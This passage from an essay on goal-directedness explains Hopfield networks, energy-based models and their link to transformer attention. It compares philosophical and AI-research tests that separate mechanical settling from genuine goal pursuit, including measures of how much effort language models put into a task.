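Suppose a network of four units stores the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). The weight between units 1 and 3 is +1, as is the weight between units 2 and 4, and the other four weights are −1. The network starts at (1, 1, 1, −1), where the second unit is wrong. Three of the six pairs agree with their weights and three do not, so the energy is 0. The second unit's input is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so it switches to −1 when it updates, and the energy falls by 6. The network is now at the stored pattern, with energy −6, and no further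 update changes it. The order of updating doesn't matter here, because the other three units would have kept their values even if they had updated first.

The network has only 16 states, so it is easy to list what happens from all of them.

| Units that differ from the pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | stays at the pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | the pattern |
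| 2 | 6 | 2 | the pattern or its negative |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | the negative of the pattern |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | stays at the negative |

From (−1, 1, −1, −1), which has three units wrong, the network settles on (−1, 1, −1, 1), the exact negative of the pattern. Nobody stored this state, but it is an attractor because reversing every unit leaves every product sᵢsⱼ the same, so the pattern and its negative have the same energy. The six states with two wrong units lie on the ridge between the basins. In these states, any unit would switch if updated, and the network ends at the pattern if a wrong unit updates first and at the negative if a right one does.

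### Too many patterns

To store several patterns, Hopfield added up the weights that would store each one alone, so the patterns interfere with one another. In simulations with 30 units and five random patterns, about 85% of runs from random starting points ended at a stored pattern or its negative. Another 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and the rest stopped very close to a stored pattern. Researchers call the unwanted attractors *spurious* states.

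When a network of 100 units stored five patterns, they were almost always stable. When it stored 15, about half were so unstable that the network moved far away even when it started exactly at the pattern. Similar patterns caused problems sooner, and two that differed in only 10 of the 100 units often merged into one attractor.

In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate how many random patterns a very large Hopfield network can store and recall. The limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns in a network of 1,000 units. At this limit, the attractor differs from the stored pattern in about 1.5% of its units. Above it, the attractors near the stored patterns disappear abruptly.

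Their calculation also shows that a state with lower energy can be a less accurate recall. The 1.5% of errors occur because they lower the energy, so the exact pattern has slightly higher energy than the attractor next to it. Above about 0.051 patterns per unit, the lowest-energy states have no substantial resemblance to any stored pattern. A network of 1,000 units holding 100 patterns can still recall them, but only because high energy barriers around the attractors stop it from reaching those lowest-energy states, where it would recall nothing.

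### What the symmetry of the weights does

The proof that energy never rises requires symmetric weights. Without them, even a network of two units can fail to settle. Suppose unit 2 affects unit 1 with a weight of +1, and unit 1 affects unit 2 with a weight of −1. When updated, unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 takes the opposite of unit 1. Starting from (1, 1) and updating the units alternately, beginning with unit 2, the network moves to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1). In each of these four states, one unit is due to switch, so the network never settles, whatever the order of updates. No function could fall at every step of this cycle, because it would have to be lower on returning to (1, 1) than it was at the start. The two players circling in self-play affect each other in the same way.

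A network with symmetric weights may never settle if its units update simultaneously. For example, two units with a weight of +1 in both directions, starting at (1, −1), copy each other's old states and so swap values forever. Networks with asymmetric weights often settle anyway. Hopfield gave networks of 30 units random asymmetric weights, and most runs reached a stable state. A few fell into a simple cycle or wandered within a small region.

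Two years later Hopfield (1984), in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons*, extended the proof to units with continuous outputs, whose inputs change smoothly over time like voltages in a circuit. With symmetric weights, this network also has an energy function and cannot oscillate. It moves much like the marble in syrup, though generally not along the steepest path down. Hopfield wrote that the motion "seeks out minima in E", which is accurate only if "seeks out" is read as it would be for a marble, without implying a goal.

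### Changing the landscape and moving within it

A Hopfield network has two processes, learning and settling, which people often conflate when they say it "minimises energy". Learning changes the weights, and so changes the energy of every state. Settling, the only one of the two that happens at recall, changes the activations, and so moves the network from one state to another while the energy of each state stays fixed.

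Before learning, all the weights in the four-unit network are zero, so all 16 states have energy 0 and the network stays in whatever state it starts in. Storing the pattern lowers the energy of two states to −6 and raises the energy of six others to 2. This makes hollows and ridges in the energy landscape, but the average over all 16 states is still 0. A formula sets the weights directly, without any descent. A learning rule that lowered every state's energy equally would store nothing, because settling depends only on differences in energy between states.

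Settling and learning also compensate for different disturbances. If a unit is switched during recall, settling can switch it back, but it doesn't repair changes to the weights. Suppose a fault reverses the sign of the three weights attached to unit 2. The attractors are now (1, 1, 1, −1) and its negative. If the network starts at the old pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), settling switches unit 2 to +1 as reliably as it used to restore it to −1. Bringing the old pattern back would require another round of learning.

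The *Boltzmann machine*, which Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed in the 1980s, uses settling to learn. Its units update at random, with a bias towards lower energy that depends on a number T, called the temperature. The network therefore never stops, but in the long run it visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). At T = 2, the four-unit network would spend about 40% of its time at the pattern, 40% at the negative and 20% elsewhere. The weights in stochastic gradient descent, which also keep fluctuating, may behave similarly. Training compares how often each pair of units agrees when data fix some of the units with how often it agrees when the network runs freely, then adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The weights change between bouts of settling and stay fixed when the trained machine is in use.

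### Finding short tours

Besides restoring stored patterns, settling can be used to look for solutions to optimization problems. In *“Neural” Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems*, Hopfield and Tank (1985) applied it to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a short route that visits every city once and returns to the start. For ten cities they simulated a grid of 100 units, with each row standing for a city and each column for a position in the tour. Each unit's output varied continuously between 0 and 1. If the unit in row A and column 6 ended near 1, city A was the sixth stop.

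They chose the weights by hand to produce a suitable energy. One part penalised grids with more than one active unit in a row or column, or with the wrong number of active units overall. Another part equalled the length of the tour when the grid represented a valid one. They started the units at nearly equal values and let the network settle. The small differences were necessary because the same tour can start at any city and run in either direction, and from a perfectly even start the network had no way to favour one version.

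Of 20 runs, 16 ended in a valid tour, and about half found one of the two shortest of the 181,440 possible tours. With 30 cities and 900 units, the results were less consistent. The network commonly found tours shorter than 7, compared with an average of 12.5 for random tours and 4.26 for the best known tour.

The energy function alone does not account for this success. When Hopfield and Tank restricted the units to two states and kept the same energy, the tours were little better than random. In the continuous version, the intermediate states correspond to many similar tours at once, and the network gradually narrows them down. In four of its 20 runs, the continuous network produced no valid tour, though it followed the same equations as in the other 16. Other researchers found that the method often produced invalid tours and depended heavily on the exact settings. Wilson and Pawley (1988),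 in *On the stability of the Travelling Salesman Problem algorithm*, looked for a satisfactory refinement and found none.

Hopfield and Tank describe one half-settled grid by writing that city A "wants to be in position 6 or 7", meaning that two units in row A were more active than their neighbours. The wording is a handy way to talk about the grid, but it attributes a desire to a city.

### Modern Hopfield networks and attention

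Classical Hopfield networks hold too few patterns to be of much use in modern AI. From 2016 onwards, several researchers replaced the energy with functions that have much narrower hollows, so that many more patterns fit without interfering. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, proposed a version with continuous states in which the number of storable random patterns grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the stored patterns are the lists of numbers x₁ to x_N, and the current state is the list ξ, the energy is, apart from a constant,

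E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β xᵢ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ

Here xᵢ·ξ measures how well pattern i matches the state, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the network favours the best match. The update rule is

ξ_new = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(β xᵢ·ξ) / Σⱼ exp(β xⱼ·ξ)

The new state is a weighted average of the stored patterns, Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, with the largest weight on the pattern that best matches the current state ξ. The gradient of the energy is ξ − Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, so each update is one step of gradient descent on the activations, with a step size of 1.

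Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network starts at (0.8, 0.2). With β = 10, one update gives roughly (0.998, 0.002), almost the first pattern. With β = 1, it gives roughly (0.65, 0.35), and further updates lead to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish attractors near a single pattern, *metastable states* that average over a group of similar patterns, and an attractor near the average of all stored patterns.

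This update has the same form as *attention*, the central operation of the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models. At each position in a text, a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query, compares it with lists called keys at other positions, and uses the matches to take a weighted average of further lists, called values. If the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, the attention weights are exactly the pᵢ above. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention mostly averages over all positions in a transformer's early layers and mostly over groups of positions in later layers.

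A language model does not necessarily settle when it uses attention. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) and *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) both state that attention matches a Hopfield update exactly only if the layer has a single attention head and its projection matrices, which turn the input into queries, keys and values, leave the input unchanged. Real transformers have many heads and learned projections. They also apply each attention layer once and pass the result on to a layer with different weights. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is often enough to get very close to a well-separated pattern, but a single step is little reason to describe the pattern as an attractor. The patterns are also not a permanent memory, because the network computes its keys afresh from each text, and the energy landscape changes with them.

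### Descending an energy to produce an answer

Some recent networks do settle, or nearly so, each time they produce an answer. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained transformers whose output is a single number, the energy of a context x together with a candidate answer ŷ. A low energy is supposed to mean that the answer fits the context. To predict the next word of a text, the system starts with random probabilities for all the words and improves them by gradient descent:

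ŷₖ₊₁ = ŷₖ − α∇E(x, ŷₖ)

The slopes here are with respect to the answer, ŷ, and the weights stay fixed. Training adds a second descent, on the weights. The training program runs a few steps on ŷ, measures the loss between the resulting answer and the correct one, and changes the weights so that the same number of steps would end nearer the correct answer. At run time there is no correct answer, so there is no loss to measure. The system descends its own learned estimate of how well an answer fits, and if that estimate is poor, even a full descent leads to a bad answer.

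In their language experiments, Gladstone and colleagues measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Extra computation on each word improved the energy-based model's results by up to 29% on text unlike its training data. An ordinary transformer can't improve this way because it makes one fixed pass per word. It can improve by writing out intermediate steps, but the models in these experiments were too small to benefit from that. One energy-based model had slightly worse perplexity than an ordinary transformer on its training text (33.4 against 31.4) but did better on three of four other sets of text, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6). The energy-based models also improved up to 35% faster than ordinary ones as the researchers increased the data, model size or computing power.

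On images, the energy-based model was compared with a diffusion model, which removes noise from a picture over many steps. For pictures noisier than any in its training data, the energy-based model removed the noise more accurately, with about 1% as many passes through the network.

This works only if the landscapes are shaped carefully during training. On a bracket-matching test, taking more steps improved perplexity by 7%, and also generating several candidates and keeping the one with the lowest energy raised the gain to 19%. But when the researchers used the same step size throughout training, extra steps made the results slightly worse. The training method favours a landscape with a single bowl around the correct answer, so the models struggle when many different answers are good, such as a request for a picture of any dog. They also need more compute to train and run. The largest had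 800 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, so the advantage at large scale is projected from the trend.

The rolling marble does nothing like keeping the lowest-energy candidate. This step compares finished answers by their height on the surface, which plain gradient descent does not do. A function that can score any proposed answer is closer to Minsky's description of a wanted state than anything in an ordinary optimiser, though it describes only an answer that fits a context.

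### Pattern completion and its users

When the four-unit network moves from (1, 1, 1, −1) to (1, −1, 1, −1), an engineer may say that it has corrected an error. The equations contain only inputs and thresholds, and the first state counts as an error because somebody chose the second as the pattern to remember. When the network moves to the negative of that pattern, it follows the same rule and reaches the same energy, but the engineer calls the result a failure.

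Hopfield noted that his network with symmetric weights is equivalent to the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down under the influence of the others. A magnet with random couplings between its atoms also has many stable states and returns to one of them after a small disturbance. Nobody says that the magnet has remembered something, because nobody chose the couplings to encode anything or reads the result. Likewise, Hopfield and Tank write that the equation their tour-finding circuit solves is "of no intrinsic interest" and serves as a program for finding an answer to somebody's question.

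People use a Hopfield network's attractors to complete patterns. Describing low energy as the network's own goal fits its behaviour badly, because the network stops in whichever energy minimum it reaches and has no way to leave for a deeper one. It would be more accurate to say that its goal is to reach whichever attractor it ends up in, but that adds nothing to a description of its motion.

The argument is weaker for networks in living things. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* reviews models in which the attractors are cell types or an animal's internal representations of places. A liver cell that remains a liver cell after a disturbance benefits the animal, whether or not anyone observes it. In such cases, we can explain whom the settling is for without referring to a user. We still have to refer to the animal, though, and the equations of settling would be the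 same without one.

### Settling networks as minimal agents

Richard Watson, who works on evolution and computation, and the biologist Michael Levin take a more generous view, in which simple networks that settle can count as very basic goal-seekers. One support for this view is William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means, which *Darwin’s agential materials*, a statement of Levin's programme, adopts. A Hopfield network reaches the same pattern from many garbled versions of it and through many orders of updating, so it has some intelligence if that is enough to meet the definition.

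The claim that goals can belong to a whole and not to its parts adds further support. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, argues that all intelligence is collective, since even a person consists of cells that have none of that person's hopes or preferences. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, from Watson's line of work, likewise argues that a neural network's cleverness comes from how its connections are organised and doesn't require clever units. In a Hopfield network, for example, each unit responds only to its weighted input and none holds the stored pattern, yet together they restore it. They can do so even after considerable damage. When Hopfield kept only one direction of each two-way connection, the network made more errors but still had stable states.

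The view also rests on continuity. Levin's *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* describes a gradual route from homeostasis (keeping some internal condition within limits) through memory and anticipation to the large-scale goals of whole animals. If evolution took that route in small steps, a sharp line between mere settling and pursuing a goal will look arbitrary. The final argument is that the view is useful. *Mind Everywhere* holds that biologists can explain how an embryo reaches its normal form despite surprises only if they treat its cells as a collective agent that finds its way among the available options.

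James's definition gives this view little support, because it presupposes a goal and concerns only how flexibly the thing reaches it. Without a separate way to identify goals, the definition is equivalent to Nagel's plasticity, and the marble in the bowl also qualifies. A defender of the view could accept that and place the marble at the very bottom of the scale. Continuity is a good reason to do so, but it is equally compatible with goals beginning somewhere further up, with a blurred lower boundary.

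A whole can have properties that none of its parts has, so a network could have a goal even if none of its units does. But this doesn't show that the network has one. A magnet also has an overall alignment that none of its atoms has, and that doesn't give the magnet a goal.

The argument from usefulness is the most promising because we can check it against results. If treating an embryo as an agent leads biologists to predict repairs they would otherwise have missed, that is evidence for the practice. But the energy function and update rule of a Hopfield network already predict everything it will do, including when it will settle on a pattern nobody stored. An observer who assumed the network was trying to recall its memories would get those cases wrong.

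A Hopfield network restores a pattern of its own activations. Even if we accept the generous view and call it an agent, its goal concerns only its own units. Such a goal is no evidence of a goal about a parcel, a city or the loss that a training program once computed.

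## Tests that tell settling from goal pursuit

A ball, a training run and a Hopfield network can all return to the same end state after a disturbance. Anyone who thinks that these systems don't pursue goals but some others do needs a further test, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several. Five systems are useful for trying out these tests: the marble in its syrup-filled bowl, plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss with one weight, the four-unit Hopfield network, a thermostat that switches a furnace on and off, and a robot whose task is to move a ball to a particular place.

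### The orthogonality condition

Nagel's orthogonality condition, as Bedau states it, requires the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble fails because its position fixes the force on it, so only one force is possible at 10 cm from the centre of a given bowl. A heating system passes because the furnace can be on or off whether the room is at 15 degrees or 25. The furnace depends on the temperature only because somebody has wired a thermometer to a switch. The robot also passes because its arm could push the ball in any direction from any position.

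Plain gradient descent fails the condition, as the marble does. With a curvature of 10 and a step size of 0.05, a weight of 1 always produces a step of −0.5. A Hopfield network also fails, because the states of the other units determine each unit's input. So far the condition separates the five systems much as most people would. It also rests on a sensible idea, that compensation is more impressive when it might not have happened.

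This result doesn't hold with momentum. When nine-tenths of the previous step carries over, a weight of 1 moves by −1.04 if the previous step was −0.6, but by +0.04, away from the minimum, if it was +0.6. The weight no longer determines the step, so the two are independent. A marble in air can likewise have any velocity at any position. But nobody would think that adding a line of code for momentum, or draining the syrup from a bowl, creates a goal.

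Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure", and Bedau shows that the result depends heavily on which variables must be independent. If any two variables count, a pendulum on a rubber band passes, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity. Most real pendulums would pass for similar reasons. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath passes. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the pendulum with the magnet, but it also excludes Nagel's own example, since the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the water in the blood. If the disturbing force must be independent of the restoring force, no working regulator passes, because a regulator works by matching the restoring force to the disturbing force.

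Nagel's last answer relied on the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Nagel concluded that the match between spread and speed comes from how the system is built and not from laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because shattering the bowl also destroys the match between disturbance and restoring force.

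Gradient descent would also meet the condition in Nagel's answer. A program, rather than a law of nature, connects a weight in a computer's memory with the next change to that weight, and an engineer can delete the relevant line. Gradient descent therefore meets the condition if we treat it as a machine, but not if we treat it as an equation. The same is true of the thermostat, which fails the condition if we write "on below 20 degrees, off above" into the equations of the room, because the temperature then fixes the state of the furnace. We have to decide what counts as a law and what counts as construction before the condition can give a clear result, and that decision largely determines the result.

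### Optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a large set of configurations towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so despite perturbations. Flint does not try to exclude the rolling ball from this definition. An optimising system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on, so a building site and its builders count as one system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day.

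This definition excludes some things. Colliding billiard balls eventually come to rest, but moving one of them changes where they all stop. A satellite pushed into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back water that has escaped.

Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². It starts at x = 1 and repeats the step

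x ← x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the following steps correct the change, and the program still arrives at 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, which is too broad. The claim holds for positive numbers up to about 15, but overwriting x with −1 leads to −1.414, the other minimum. Overwriting it with 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero. With 30, the next value is about −78, and the numbers grow until the program fails.

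Flint then compares a ball in a valley with the same ball plus a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. The ball alone recovers from changes to its position and velocity, but it will not roll to the bottom if someone turns it into a cube or puts a barrier across the slope. The robot can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore sees the difference as one of degree, with many possible systems in between. The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect, since changing a single bit in the robot's memory could disable it, and a change of sign could make it carry the ball to the highest point.

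Flint proposes three measures for comparing such systems. *Robustness* is the range of disturbances from which the system recovers. *Duality* is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot is clearly separate from the vase it moves, but a growing tree has no clear division of this kind. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot take the vase somewhere else, but a change that small generally won't make a ball roll to a different place.

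Gradient descent, unlike the marble, is retargetable. In the square-root program, changing the 2 in x² − 2 to a 3 flips one bit, and the program then finds the square root of three just as reliably. In a large training run, altering one example usually makes little difference, but reversing the sign of the loss turns descent into ascent. Hopfield networks are retargetable too. Reversing three weights in the four-unit network gave it a different pair of attractors. The orthogonality condition, however, groups gradient descent and Hopfield networks with the marble, at least when we describe the systems by their equations. The pendulum with a magnet underneath is the opposite case because it has two independent restoring forces, but no microscopic change will send it elsewhere.

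Even the ball is retargetable if its bowl is shallow enough. Suppose a dish is a metre wide and its rim is only 1.25 mm higher than its centre. Raising one edge by a millimetre moves the lowest point about 10 cm. Retargetability therefore depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes, and the target in an almost flat dish is very sensitive even though the dish contains nothing like a representation of that target.

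In the square-root program, by contrast, the constant does specify the answer, as the number whose square is 2. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought a goal-directed process needs something similar. On his view, as Okasha explains, an evolved program guides the process and encodes its goal, whereas a ball in a bowl only follows natural laws. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed and has no goal. The same objection applies to the square-root program. We can easily make it find a different number, but we have little reason to think it wants to find any number.

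A review appended to Flint's essay makes the more basic criticism that this is the standard definition of an attractor. It points out that the clause about perturbations adds nothing, because a perturbed system that is still in the basin will still reach the target. The reviewer thinks the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent bring about an outcome in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. That is a good reason to separate the robot from the ball if the robot can learn its way around an unfamiliar valley, but a weaker reason to deny goals to a robot that cannot learn or an animal with fixed instincts.

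### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea also prefer degrees to a sharp line. They count the moves that take something closer to its goal and correct for the number that would do so by chance:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Persistence is P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R), where G is the number of moves towards the goal, N is the total number of moves, and R is the proportion of moves towards the goal that random movement would produce. In one stretch of a channel, bacteria made 13,748 of 26,303 moves towards higher concentrations of an attractive chemical. This is 52.3%, against 50% by chance, so P is about 0.05. A human subject moved one finger over a metal plate marked with a grid to find a hidden heat source. When the finger was between one and two units from the source, 89 of 136 moves brought it closer. Chance would have produced 38%, so P is 0.44.

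Lee and McShea measure plasticity as Q = 1/S, where S is how much longer the path becomes for each extra unit of starting distance. A straight path to the goal gives a Q of 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 or 0.50, depending on where they drew the finishing line, and the human scored 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against reading much into the comparison, because the two tasks were so different. But they conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the human was more persistent and the bacteria more plastic.

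The marble creeps straight to the centre, so it scores a perfect 1 on both P and Q. Gradient descent's score depends on the step size, even when the loss and update rule stay the same. In the one-weight bowl with a curvature of 10, a step size of 0.05 also gives 1 on both. With a step size of 0.19, every step ends closer to the minimum, so P is 1, but the weight jumps from side to side and travels 19 times its starting distance, so Q is 0.05. With a step size of 0.21, every step ends further away, and P is −1. The marble's perfect score shows that these numbers measure how directly something approaches an end, whether or not that end is a goal.

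### Goals that a system never reaches

Measures of success also work poorly for goals that are never reached. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, though neither could have provided feedback to guide the search. A natural remedy is to define goals by what a system would do in other circumstances, as with the cat at the empty mousehole. Tugby argues that the obvious definitions of this kind face counterexamples familiar from the philosophical debate about dispositions such as fragility.

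Three cases are counterexamples to the definition that a cat has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if it would catch one that appeared. First, the cat may be waiting for a mouse while its owner is ready to offer it salmon the moment one comes out. The cat would then forget the mouse, so the definition wrongly implies that it was never waiting for one. Second, a hawk may always misjudge its strike because of confusing shadows and only wound its prey. The definition implies that its goal is to wound. Third, the cat would also go after a bowl of cream, though it isn't waiting for one. Requiring the cat to keep the same state of mind would deal with the salmon but not the hawk. A proviso that nothing gets in the way would deal with both, but not with the cream. And unless we can say what counts as getting in the way, the proviso makes the definition trivial, because any failure could be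 explained by saying that something got in the way.

Training runs have the same problem. An engineer may write a script that halts a run if the loss suddenly jumps. If someone then scrambles the weights, the script stops the run and the loss does not fall again. That would be a poor reason to think the update rule had a weaker tendency to lower the loss before the script intervened.

Tugby instead suggests that goal-directedness is a real property of a system that explains what it would do, much as some philosophers think fragility explains why a glass would break. This avoids having to list every possible interference. It doesn't help us decide which systems have the property, though, because the marble's tendency to roll to the bottom is as real as the glass's tendency to break. We still need tests for that, and the counterexamples show that a failure may be due to interference and that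 a success may be compatible with several different goals.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of the system's choices. One assumes that the system is pursuing a given utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the other assumes that it chooses at random.

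For a single decision d in a situation s, the prediction from the goal has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s])

where E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect after that decision, and the sum runs over all the available decisions d′. The number β sets how competent the imagined pursuer is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The measure is

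MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available decisions and the average is over what the system actually does. Choosing the best β allows a clumsy system to count as pursuing the goal too.

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2, which predicts exactly that rate. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids it gets the same score, because pursuing the opposite of a goal counts as equally goal-directed. A mouse with no influence on the outcome scores zero.

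MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small simulated grid where wind could blow an agent towards a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

A marble in a trough scores higher on MEG than the 80% mouse. If we treat its direction as a decision, it always rolls right from the left-hand side and left from the right-hand side, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of reaching the bottom. MEG gives this result because it compares the goal only with random behaviour, and not with a mechanical explanation such as gravity, which predicts the marble perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention earlier work by Orseau and others that does make this comparison, by estimating whether a system is an agent or "just a device". That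 seems a better test for the marble, although the result would depend on which mechanical explanations the device category included.

The four-unit Hopfield network's score depends strongly on which situations are included. If at most one unit is wrong, every update moves the network towards the stored pattern or leaves it unchanged, and the score for that pattern is 0.69 per update. If the units start in random states, half the updates favour the pattern and half favour its negative, so the score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that any system that acts predictably gets the top score if the goal may refer to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

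The table gives the results for all five systems. Orthogonality was judged from their equations except where noted. The MEG scores are for one choice between two options, and "1, 1" means perfect persistence and plasticity.

| System | Orthogonality | Recovers from | Small change that redirects it | Lee and McShea's measures | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in syrup | fails | pushes within the bowl | none, unless the bowl is almost flat | 1, 1 | 0.69 |
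| Gradient descent, one weight | fails; passes with momentum or as a machine | changes to the weight | one constant in the program | 1, 1 with small steps | 0.69 with small steps |
| Four-unit Hopfield network | fails; passes as a machine | one switched unit | the signs of three weights | persistence 1 near the pattern | 0.69 near the pattern, 0 over all states |
| Thermostat and furnace | passes as a machine | cold nights, open windows | a turn of the dial | near 1, 1 until it reaches the set temperature | 0.69 if it always switches correctly |
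| Robot moving a ball | passes | barriers, someone moving the ball | a stored coordinate | depends on its skill | up to 0.69 |

Only the range of disturbances clearly sets the robot apart from the other systems. On the last two measures, a clumsy robot would score worse than the marble. Retargetability separates the marble from the other four, but it groups a ten-line program with the robot. A combined test that required both retargetability and a wide range of recoveries would favour the robot. The thermostat would then be a borderline case, as it has been in this debate since the 1940s.

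### Effort towards a given goal

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

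A score of 1 means that the model used all its relevant ability, even if it did the task badly.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the height. The researchers also had the model measure single blocks as a separate task, and used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the tower task. The model's score is its gain in height over choosing blocks at random, divided by the gain in the simulation. With three blocks, a random pair gives a tower of 15 cm on average, so a model that averages 15.6 cm when the simulation gives 16.2 cm scores 0.6/1.2, or 0.5.

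Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full effort on some tasks. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability. The models' ranking was similar across four tasks, which suggests the score reflects something fairly general about each model. A system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped on the tower task, but not enough to reach full effort.

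Another experiment closely resembles Minsky's case of Builder, whose tower somebody knocks over. The models had to stack 15 blocks, and the simulated tower collapsed when it reached a certain height. They could then rebuild it or give up. Their willingness to rebuild mostly matched their ranking on the other tasks, but the Gemini models were exceptions.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model has weak goals. As Everitt and colleagues note, developers may have trained it to keep its answers short, which would compete with careful measuring. Their score covers only the goal in the prompt, not any that training may have produced. It also can't distinguish goal pursuit from settling, because a marble always uses its full capacity to reach the bottom and so would presumably score 1. The measure is useful once we have decided on other grounds to treat a system as an agent with a task.

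### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. In one of their variations on the mouse example, there is no cheese, and a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering about. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and heading for the hole looks the same as moving at random.

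These cases are less of a problem for MEG than they seem. MEG would be zero in both, provided the model records that the mouse's choice makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues interpret a zero as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. As with the cat at the empty mousehole, it is reasonable for a measure to detect nothing when there is nothing to observe.

A stronger objection is that tests of behavior can't identify a goal exactly. A mouse that runs to the cheese in the grid may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something to eat, or cheese now but not tomorrow. All of these fit its behavior. More experiments could rule some out, for example by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that each choose based on what the other will do. Models that allow for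 this quickly become too large to compute.

MEG depends on the variables, the utility function and the range of situations we choose. Once these are fixed, anyone who calculates it correctly will get the same number, just as a train has a definite speed once we choose what to measure it against. Goal-directedness is therefore not merely a matter of opinion, although people can still disagree about which choices are sensible. A claim that a system has a certain goal should say which outcomes it covers and in which circumstances it is supposed to hold. Otherwise, two people can test the same system, get different answers and both be right.

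Some proposals define goals by more than present behaviour. One ties a thing's goal to its selection history, so a heart's goal is to beat because beating is why natural selection preserved hearts. Another requires an inner representation of the goal that helps produce the behaviour. This would cover goals that a system never reaches, although Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally have such representations. A third is based on self-maintenance. In accounts that *Teleology* describes, the parts of a living thing maintain the organisation they depend on, and the living thing's goals are the stable states in which it can continue to exist.

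## The training process and the policy it leaves behind

Two policies that come out of the same training with the same loss can do opposite things once they are in use. If a policy's goal comes from its selection history, both have the same goal, a low loss, because training changed their weights until the loss was low.

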